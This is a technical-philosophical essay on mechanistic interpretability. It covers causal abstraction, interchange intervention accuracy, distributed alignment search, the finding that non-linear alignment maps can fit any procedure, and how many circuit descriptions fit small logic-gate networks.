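Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention, applying it to the procedure and running the procedure. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, summarise a condition of this kind by saying that the order of running and mapping does not matter. Every intervention on the procedure must also have a counterpart on the network. This excludes Putnam's rock, because nothing in the rock corresponds to the rules that the run never used.

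The definition so far puts few limits on the maps. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable of the procedure its own group of network variables and a function that determines the variable's value from the values in that group. The groups cannot overlap, and they play much the same role as Chalmers's separate regions.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Code the four objects as 0s and 1s, A1 to A4, and let same(x, y) be 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. Procedure M is then:

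B1 = same(A1, A2)
B2 = same(A3, A4)
C = same(B1, B2)

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network with hand-chosen weights that carries out M. The first two units of its first hidden layer hold max(0, A1 − A2) and max(0, A2 − A1). Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one is 1. The next two units do the same for the second pair. A second hidden layer and an output unit turn these four numbers into one that is zero if the two relations agree and positive if they don't.

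Here B1 corresponds to the first two units and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to the next two in the same way, and C is 1 when the final number is zero or less. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction breaks down into three operations, and this one uses all three. It leaves out the second hidden layer, merges two units into one variable, and merges two activation patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into the single value "different".

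An interchange intervention tests the match by copying activations from the network's run on a donor input into its run on a base input. Take (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the donor. Each gives the answer 0, because one pair matches and the other doesn't. The donor's second pair matches, so its two units for B2 are both 0. The experimenter copies those zeros into the run on the base input, where the first pair matches. M predicts same(1, 1) = 1, and the network gives that answer. Since the copied values come from a real run, the experimenter never sets these units to values that no input could produce.

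Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output that the procedure predicts:

IIA = interventions with the predicted output ÷ interventions performed.

Pairing each of the sixteen possible base inputs with each of the sixteen possible donors gives 256 interventions on B2. The network gives the predicted answer after all of them, so its IIA for B2 is 100%.

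Real networks usually fall short of this, and a lower score can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a flaw made the network treat (0, 1) as a matching second pair. M would then fail for every donor ending in (0, 1), a quarter of the total, and the IIA for B2 would drop to 75%. A modified procedure that includes this exception would score 100%, so by the exact definition the network carries out the modified procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that M might still explain the network better, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

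This is the same choice as with the pupil who forgets to carry, and an IIA score can't settle it. The mechanistic account of computation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does allow for errors, because it holds that the parts of a computing system have functions to perform.

### Quantities spread over several units

In trained networks, the variables of a procedure seldom correspond to separate groups of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers looking for M in a network that had learned the pairs task couldn't find it by assigning B1 and B2 to sets of units, but did find it after rotating a layer's activation space.

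A layer with two units, u and v, shows why rotation can help. Suppose the sum u + v carries B1 and the difference v − u carries B2. Overwriting v alone would disturb both. But an experimenter can calculate the sum and difference, change only the difference, and convert the result back into values for u and v. Apart from a change of scale, the sum and difference are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees.

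A one-to-one change of variables like this is called a translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a network implements a procedure if the procedure is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. The translation must come from a permitted class, such as the linear translations, but their definition doesn't specify which class. In the corresponding experiment, a distributed interchange intervention, the experimenter translates the base and donor activations into the new variables, replaces the base's value for one variable with the donor's, translates back and continues the run.

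One-to-one translation does not cover every way a network might store information. Englberger and Dhami consider three concepts that lie along three directions in a plane. Two numbers fix any point in a plane, so the three concepts cannot vary independently, and no one-to-one translation can turn the plane into three separate variables. Englberger and Dhami use a more general kind of map for such cases.

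### The same answers through different variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast M with a second procedure, M*, which gives the same answer on all sixteen inputs:

D1 = same(A1, A2)
D2 = the final answer, calculated directly from A1, A2, A3 and A4
C = D2

The direct calculation of D2 could be anything that gives the right answers, including a table of sixteen stored results. Does a device that follows M* also carry out M? The obvious test pairs B1 with D1 and B2 with D2, and the base and donor from before show what happens:

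| Run | D1 | D2 | same(D1, D2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with D2 from the donor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with same(D1, D2) from the donor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

M predicts an output of 1 when B2 comes from the donor run, but copying the donor's D2 gives 0. Relabelling D2 wouldn't help, because D2 is 0 in both original runs, while B2 is 0 in the base run and 1 in the donor run. M is therefore not a constructive abstraction of M*. Over all 256 combinations of base and donor, copying D2 gives the predicted output 128 times, so the IIA is 50%.

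Under another translation, B1 is still D1, but B2 is same(D1, D2). This translation is legitimate because D1 and B2 determine D2, which equals same(D1, B2). The donor's value for B2 is now same(0, 0) = 1. To give the base run that value while leaving D1 at 1, the experimenter has to set D2 to 1. The output then becomes 1, as M predicts. All 256 interventions succeed under this translation.

Some matching interventions are more complicated. To set B1 to 1 without changing B2, the experimenter must fix D1 at 1 and also replace the mechanism for D2 so that it computes same(A3, A4) and ignores the first pair.

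Both tests used the same device, procedure and inputs, but the IIA for B2 rose from 50% to 100% when the variables changed. An IIA score therefore depends on the choice of variables as well as on the network and the procedure. The low score shows that D2 does not hold B2, but it doesn't rule out M under other choices of variables. The high score supports M only if same(D1, D2) is an acceptable variable.

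One argument for accepting that M* implements M is that the translation loses no information and lets an experimenter control the output exactly as M describes, one variable at a time. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count this as implementation in a minimal sense. They acknowledge a strong intuition that M* does not really implement M, but attribute it to ideas about what makes a good explanation.

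Two further points support the intuition. First, nothing in M* uses D1. If an engineer removed D1, every output would stay the same, but the translation would no longer exist, because D2 can't record both B1 and B2 by itself. So M is present in the device only because of a part that plays no role in producing the answer. Second, the translation carries out part of M. To choose the new value of D2, the experimenter compares B1 with B2, which is the last step the device was supposed to perform.

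These are good reasons to deny that M* uses procedure M, but the definition has to include them as limits on which translations are allowed. For example, same(D1, D2) is not a weighted sum of D1 and D2, so a researcher who considered only weighted sums would never try it. A theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 shows that the definition excludes very little if there are no limits at all. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that a claim of implementation can still be far from trivial relative to one specific way of regarding a system. Researchers can specify a way of regarding a network by stating the variables and the permitted translations before they run the experiment.

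## Can any procedure be found in any network?

The 45-degree rotation that separates two variables in a layer of two units was easy to find by hand. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers train a translation instead.

### Distributed alignment search

The usual method is distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses a trained network, a proposed procedure and a layer in which to look for the procedure's variables, and decides how many of the translated numbers each variable gets. In the standard version, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the translation is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. The network's weights stay fixed while the search repeats four steps:

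1. Choose a base input, one or more variables of the procedure, and a donor input for each variable.
2. Run the procedure on the base input with those variables set to their donor values, and record its answer, y.
3. Make the matching distributed interchange intervention on the network, copying the donors' translated numbers for the chosen variables into the base run.
4. Adjust the translation slightly to raise the probability that the network gives y.

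Over many examples, the search minimises the sum of

−log p(y | base input, intervention).

The researcher then measures IIA on new interventions. No step directly checks that the translated numbers stand for the procedure's intermediate values. A high score means that some permitted translation makes the network's outputs match the procedure's. How much that reveals about the network depends on which translations the researcher permits.

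### What happens if every translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered the case where the translation can be any one-to-one function. They proved that every procedure for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
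- At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the procedure its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A procedure "fits" a network if the two agree under every intervention that copies values from other runs, including runs that earlier interventions have altered. Researchers normally use interventions of this kind.

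The conditions are fairly mild. Texts and digital images can be listed. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail because a language model may be unable to rank some words first, but this seems rare.

Procedure M, which compares two pairs of objects and then compares the results, illustrates the main step of the proof. Each input can be read as a binary number, so (0, 0, 0, 1) is input 1 and (1, 0, 1, 1) is input 11. The example uses a layer with three units. Each of the sixteen inputs produces different activations there, so a translation can turn the activations for input n into (n, n, n). B1 gets the first number, B2 gets the second, and the third is unused. Each number identifies the input, so it determines whether the first pair matches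 and whether the second pair does.

Copying the second number from the run on input 11 into the run on input 1 gives (1, 11, 1), which no ordinary run produces. The first pair of input 1 matches and so does the second pair of input 11, so M predicts the answer 1. The translation's designer can translate (1, 11, 1) back into any unused activations, and picks some that make the rest of the network answer 1. Three numbers from 0 to 15 can form 4,096 combinations. Sixteen come from ordinary runs, and the designer handles the other 4,080 the same way. There are always enough unused activations, because a small enough change to activations that clearly favour one answer doesn't change the answer. The argument also works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are more real numbers than items in any list.

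The network contributes very little to this success. It keeps the inputs distinct and can produce each answer, but the comparison happens in the translation. Crediting the network with the comparison is the same mistake as crediting a lookup table with a carry. Yet this construction meets the requirements for counterfactuals and separate parts that rule out Putnam's rock.

If all one-to-one translations are allowed, every procedure that solves the task describes the network under some translation. The claim that an adding network uses a carry would be true under some translations and false under others. Only claims that hold for every procedure with the same outputs would still be definitely true or false, and those are claims about behaviour.

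### Can such translations be learned?

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find these translations in practice. Sutter and colleagues accept that the translation in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so they also searched for translations using increasingly powerful maps.

Their first task was again to judge whether two pairs show the same relation, but each object was now a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. They tested three procedures:

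- **Both comparisons:** compare each pair, then compare the results, as in M.
- **Left comparison:** compare the first pair, then work out the answer in one step from that result and the other two objects.
- **First object:** copy the first object, then work out the answer in one step from the copy and the other three objects.

They tried each procedure with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so the search can only assign individual units to variables. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, here with ten layers, more than the network under study had. For each procedure they generated 1.28 million interventions for training and 10,000 for testing.

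The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the IIA of the two comparison procedures fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear maps, both procedures scored close to 100% in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% for the both-comparisons procedure even on networks with random weights, which had not learned any procedure.

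Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on the name-completion task, with sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The proposed procedure uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Of four models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the procedure aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. It also aligned with the two smaller trained models, which can't do the task, although less well than before training.

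A network that gets the answers wrong can match a procedure that gets them right because these experiments calculated IIA from runs with interventions. The map can change the output only when an intervention alters something. If nothing is copied, translating the activations and translating them back has no effect, so the network still fails. Causal abstraction in the exact sense also requires agreement on ordinary runs, so these models don't carry out the procedure. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA would reveal such cases, but it would not help to choose between procedures for a network that performs the task well.

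### Two rival procedures

The two comparison procedures are not real rivals, because the left-comparison procedure is just M with less detail. Sutter and colleagues provide a better test with a task about three pairs. Let P, Q and R be true when the first, second and third pairs match. The answer is

(P and Q) or (Q and R),

which always equals

Q and (P or R).

The first formula gives a procedure with the intermediate results "P and Q" and "Q and R". The second gives one with the intermediate results "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first procedure and another to follow the second, by adjusting the weights until interventions on the second layer had the predicted effects. They then looked for both procedures in each network:

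| Procedure built into the network | Map | IIA for (P and Q) or (Q and R) | IIA for Q and (P or R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Identity or linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Non-linear | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | Identity or linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | Non-linear | close to 100% | close to 100% |

This is their strongest evidence, because they knew which procedure each network had been trained to follow. That procedure fit better than its rival under the simpler maps, but the two fit about equally well under the non-linear maps, even on test examples not used in the search.

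### The procedure that did not fit

The first-object procedure stayed near 50%, which is chance level, with every kind of map, even though the theorem suggests a perfect translation should exist. Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the non-linear map could fit its own training examples. It scored at most 55% on them when trained on all 1.28 million, but over 99% when trained on only 1,000. They concluded that the map could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function the theorem requires.

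The activations still carried information about the first object, since no two of the 1.28 million sampled inputs had the same activations. But the network had made some inputs very hard to tell apart. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activations was about 0.0003 for inputs that agreed on both relations and 0.015 for inputs that did not. The corresponding distances between the inputs themselves were 0.085 and 0.16. The network had moved inputs that it could treat alike closer together, and the first-object procedure requires a map that separates them again.

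Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the translations are strikingly difficult to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the first-object procedure, but the same kind of map learned the comparison procedures almost perfectly. The failure suggests that limiting a map's capacity can exclude procedures that depend on information the network has almost discarded, though a larger map might have succeeded.

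A low score can also come from a poor search. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the training loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly fell. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the procedure was absent. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the name experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model. They found no good alignment for one version that had learned the task, and they suspected that the cause was how they had trained the map.

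### Testing the map on new inputs

In the main name experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest model with separate sets of names for training and testing. The map for the untrained model now failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored reasonably high.

Requiring a map to work on new names therefore removes the false success on the untrained model, which probably depended on the map having been trained on the same names. It is less clear whether this requirement can also distinguish between rival procedures in a trained network. The name experiment tested only one procedure, and the three-pairs experiment drew its test inputs from the same distribution as its training inputs. A harder test would train a map for each of two rival procedures and compare the maps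 on a kind of input that neither was trained on.

### Why linear maps?

The proof fails if only linear maps are allowed, because the designer can no longer choose separately where each combination of numbers goes. An orthogonal matrix for a layer of 16 units has only 120 independent parameters, and changing any of them moves many combinations at once.

The three-pairs experiment seems to support this restriction, but Sutter and colleagues had trained those networks to keep the procedure's variables in separate groups of units, where a linear map could easily find them. The result doesn't show that a linear map would find a procedure that a network stored in another way.

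The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes of activation space. One reason to expect this is that each unit begins by taking a weighted sum, so a network can easily use a quantity stored this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention work on arithmetic, factual recall and syntax that relies on the hypothesis. They also describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that don't fit it. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses in its computation.

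Researchers also disagree about what counts as an exception to the linear representation hypothesis. Language models seem to place the days of the week around a circle, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a non-linear representation. They also mention a broader reading of the hypothesis, in which a linear feature can have several dimensions. The circle would fit that reading, because it lies in a plane and a linear map can isolate a plane.

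The success of linear maps doesn't settle the matter, because a search that considers only linear maps can't find anything else. Comparing linear and non-linear maps is more informative. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's IIA rose roughly with the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this result inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

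Linear maps may therefore need limits of their own. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* limits them in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Such maps can't amplify a very faint signal.

### The price of a complicated map

Another approach is to allow non-linear maps but penalize complex ones. Researchers have already debated this for probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, so its success does not show that the network represents or uses that property.

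One response was the control task, in which researchers give words arbitrary labels and train a probe to predict them. A probe that does well on this task can memorise labels, so its success on the real property is weaker evidence about the network. Other researchers plotted accuracy against complexity or measured how compactly a probe could encode the labels. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate about probes was never resolved and that alignment maps raise it again.

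Complexity can still be useful for comparisons. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later. The procedure became easier to extract as the model learned the task, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown. But if one procedure reaches 95% accuracy with a linear map and another reaches 99% with a two-layer map, a researcher needs a rule for weighing accuracy against complexity to choose between them, and neither the theorem nor the experiments provide one.

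### Accepting the result

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive notion of implementation because even a strange translation gives an experimenter control over the network. They count M* as implementing M for the same reason. They suggest that we could read the theorem as a recipe for such control, although not always a practical one.

They deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Besides understanding the cases they have already observed, people usually also want to know how a system will handle new inputs or what it will do after more training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by procedure M and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. That prediction depends on how she carries out M, because the arrows have to reach the same internal variable that registered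 whether two faces matched.

The translation in the proof makes no such prediction because its table covers only sixteen inputs. To add an entry for a seventeenth, the designer would first have to work out what the procedure should do with that input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that better-chosen variables help with prediction. The paper tests two methods for predicting whether a language model's answers will be correct, on tasks that include manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One method checks whether the model's activations carry the key variables of a procedure, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both did better than methods based on features chosen without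 regard to their causal role. In one example of unfamiliar input, a model that had learned to judge whether a price lies between two numbers was given prices in a different currency.

This is good evidence that causal variables found with linear maps can reveal something about behaviour beyond the original examples. It is weaker evidence for linear maps in particular because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard report, Huang and colleagues used only linear translations. Predicting success also doesn't always identify a procedure, because two rival procedures that share the decisive variable could predict the same successes and failures.

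Choosing between procedures by how well they explain the network also changes what researchers disagree about. Two people could agree that a network implements both procedures in the three-pairs task and still argue about which one explains its answers. They have a reason to prefer one procedure if it better predicts the answers to new inputs, but if both predict equally well, then on this account there is no further fact about implementation to discover.

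### Blocks of variables

Some changes of variables are harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts with a correct description that assigns each concept to its own block of variables. Some learning methods can recover such a block only up to a re-encoding of the numbers inside it, a property called block-identifiability. Two models might therefore encode the same concept differently, so it is useful to know whether interventions on their blocks would still mean the same thing.

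Zaghw and colleagues prove that every description built on a given set of blocks still holds after a researcher re-encodes each block separately by any one-to-one function and then rearranges the variables. The researcher must update the description so that its assignment of concepts moves with the variables. Any other change breaks at least one of these descriptions, although it may leave others intact.

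A small example shows the problem with mixing blocks. Suppose X1 and X2 are separate blocks that each hold 0 or 1, and we replace X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they agree, and let Y2 be X2. To set X1 to 0, an experimenter now has to make Y1 equal to Y2, so the intervention no longer fixes a variable at a constant. Recovering X1 also requires both new variables. Apart from swapping 0 and 1, this is the change of variables that made M fit M*, the device that calculates the final answer directly.

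Once the blocks are fixed, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be safe. A very non-linear function can re-encode a block without changing the meaning of interventions on it, while a rotation that mixes two blocks can break a description even though it is linear.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept only the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They then changed a concept in the reference model, translated the edited block into each of the four, and compared the outputs with the correct result. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. This was a much easier setting than a language model, because they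 had designed the models to suit the data and used labelled examples to match blocks with concepts.

The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the original description are given. Distributed alignment search has to find its blocks by mixing a network's units, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the blocks the search could find are correct.

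## How many descriptions fit one small network?

Several descriptions can fit a network even when each intermediate value has to correspond to whole units, without any rotation or trained map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list candidate descriptions and test them one by one. They wanted to know whether only one description would pass the tests that researchers already use and, if not, how many would.

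### Two search strategies

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to look for a description. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its units compute. In "what-then-where", they start with a proposed procedure and look for the parts of the network that hold its intermediate results, as in distributed alignment search.

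The test for a circuit is its error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network when everything outside the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit has an error of zero. To interpret a circuit, Méloux and colleagues gave each unit a logic gate, such as AND, and a cut-off that separates activations that count as 0 from those that count as 1. These choices must be consistent, meaning that applying the gates to the values read in one layer must give the same result as running the network one layer further and reading the values there.

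A proposed procedure must have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% for every intermediate variable. This test is harder than the consistency test for circuits, which uses only ordinary runs.

### The exclusive-or network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, with 18 connections. A single weighted sum followed by a cut-off can't compute exclusive-or, so the network needs intermediate results. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 in either case.

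The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,543 descriptions in total. For the procedure-first search, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures. Both reached an IIA of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways, not counting any mapping contained in another. Both totals are too low, because the procedure-first search covered only two procedures and the circuit-first search left out gates spread over several units.

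### What the 45,543 descriptions disagree about

Méloux and colleagues count two descriptions as incompatible if they propose different procedures, or if they place the same procedure in different parts of the network. Someone who only wants to know which procedure the network uses would not call the second case a conflict.

An appendix describes another exclusive-or network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. That circuit has two units in each hidden layer. The cut-offs imply that each unit has three levels of activation, one for each possible number of 1s in the input. In an interpretation, each activation counts as either 0 or 1, depending on the cut-off, so two of the levels have to be merged. One first-layer unit computes "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321.

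The 24 interpretations come from three independent choices:

| What varies | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which first-layer unit computes "not both" and which computes "neither" | 2 |
| What the later gates would do with combinations that never occur in ordinary runs | 4 |
| Where the cut-offs lie in the second layer | 3 |

The choice in the top row concerns only location. The middle row exists because some combinations of values are impossible in ordinary runs. If neither input is 1, they cannot both be 1, so "neither" is never true while "not both" is false. Two gates that differ only in that case both pass the consistency test. The choice of cut-offs does change the intermediate results. For example, it determines whether one second-layer unit records "both inputs are 1" or only "the inputs are equal".

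All 24 interpretations agree that the first layer computes "not both" and "neither", so for this circuit that claim is determinate under the consistency test, even though the interpretation is not identifiable. A description that let each unit take three values, to record how many inputs are 1, would also fit every ordinary run. There are multiple interpretations partly because they force a three-level unit into two values.

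Interventions leave far fewer candidates. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four passed, with 12 mappings between them. Two of the four are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

These formulas use the same units with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so they count as one procedure even by Moschovakis's strict standard. The other two formulas repeat the check on "A or B" at the end, and they too differ from each other only in their labels. The 12 mappings therefore reduce to two procedures, and the second is the first with a redundant step added. All 12 include a unit for "both" and a unit for "neither", up to a change of labels.

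Méloux and colleagues found the same pattern across their basic set of networks, with an average of 2.7 procedures and about 10 mappings per network, compared with about 107,000 circuit interpretations. The explanation still isn't identifiable, but the very large totals are poor estimates of how many procedures fit a network.

### Wider layers, more tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

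Much of this growth could happen even if every network used a single procedure. A circuit can include or omit a connection that never affects the answer, so ten such connections turn one perfect circuit into 1,024. A duplicate unit also gives the same intermediate result a second possible location.

Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. Networks with three units in each hidden layer had fewer descriptions per gate as they learned more gates at once. Beyond four gates, the change was no longer significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease, because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity.

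*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* investigated which conditions make circuits unique, again in small networks trained on logic tasks. Networks with wider layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway but made their circuits more redundant. A network can therefore have a single causal pathway and still contain many perfect circuits.

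In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas proposes designing models so that their internals are less arbitrary, for instance by requiring smoothness during training. The weak results for sparsity suggest that the choice of constraint would matter a great deal.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It takes 784 pixel values and has hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units. They treated everything from the first three-unit layer onwards as a separate network and found 3,209 valid circuits in it. Each of these can be joined to any valid circuit for the earlier layers, including those layers taken whole, so the full classifier has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This extends the result to more realistic data, but all the variation they counted is in a part as small as the exclusive-or network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*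 (2026) gives evidence of non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The rival circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, so redundancy may not account for every case.

### Testing what a circuit leaves out

The natural rule for choosing among perfect circuits, taking the smallest, fails in a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It answers 1 if either unit is 1, so its answer always equals X. Removing a unit means fixing it at 0.

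The circuit with only A is perfect, and so is the circuit with only B. Choosing the smallest leaves these two tied. Since the units play identical roles, no measure of simplicity that treats them alike can break the tie. An experimenter can do better by setting one unit to 1 while X is 0:

| System | Ordinary runs | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | answer equals X | 1 | 1 |
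| Circuit with A only | answer equals X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | answer equals X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | answer equals X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network every time. It is the largest of the three, so a researcher who preferred sparse circuits would have discarded it.

The smaller circuits conflict only if a researcher claims that each one contains everything the network uses. A is enough to produce the answer, and so is B. This situation also arises outside invented examples. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found separate groups of neurons in small language models that could each change the same answer.

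Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar standard for circuits, requiring researchers to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. The causal standard is harder to apply to a large network. It was obvious which interventions would distinguish the circuits in the example with A and B, but researchers may not know which to try when the active pathway varies with the input.

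Testing more inputs is a weaker remedy. A logic gate has only four possible inputs, but a network that computes one will also accept values like 0.9 or 10, and two circuits that are perfect on the original four might respond differently to those values. In 2026, researchers tried this on exclusive-or networks with two units in each hidden layer and still could not settle on one circuit. In one network, the circuit that agreed better with the full network under noise did worse than another circuit on inputs far outside the training range. That network had been trained on inputs without noise, so its training had not determined how it should respond to either kind of input.

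### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. This fits a realist view of interpretability, in which a network carries out one particular procedure and the aim is to discover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this view requires the true procedure to be identifiable, though the paper does not reject realism.

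When several descriptions fit a network with 18 connections, a realist has less reason than in most sciences to hope that better evidence will decide between them, because researchers already know every weight and can make any intervention they like. If two descriptions predict the same result for every possible intervention, it is hard to say what further fact would make one true and the other false. The realist can instead claim only what the descriptions that fit have in common, such as the values for "both" and "neither" in the exclusive-or network.

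Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control a system. Méloux and colleagues compare rival descriptions of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same experimental predictions. Rival descriptions would be harmless in the same way if they agreed about everything someone wanted to predict or control. But the circuits with only A and only B agree on every ordinary run and disagree about interventions, so a pragmatist has to specify which predictions matter.

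*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to do this. A researcher states a set of questions about the network and how often each arises, the explanations that are allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

IIA is a special case. If the questions are interchange interventions, all equally frequent, and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then IIA = 1 − L(e). Once the questions, their frequencies and D are fixed, it is an objective matter which explanations have the lowest error. Adding questions can rule out explanations that were perfect before, but can never make an imperfect one perfect. Researchers can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but the framework requires them to disclose the choice.

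Pluralists hold that a complex system can have several correct explanations because people have different purposes or describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless variety by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the kind of description allowed. They seem not to have excluded all of it, since "not both" and "neither" can be two coarse descriptions of one unit that registers how many inputs are 1.

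### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) claimed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that distributed alignment search can find a direction in activation space that controls a network's output even though the network does not normally use that direction. They called this an interpretability illusion.

They illustrated it with a network that copies its input. For input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

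0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The third unit appears to do all the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but always stays at 0. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 5, along one direction at a time:

| Direction copied | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
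|---|---|---|
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Sum of first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Difference of first and second | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |

Copying the sum works as well as copying the third unit because the variation in the first unit moves the second away from 0, which activates a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

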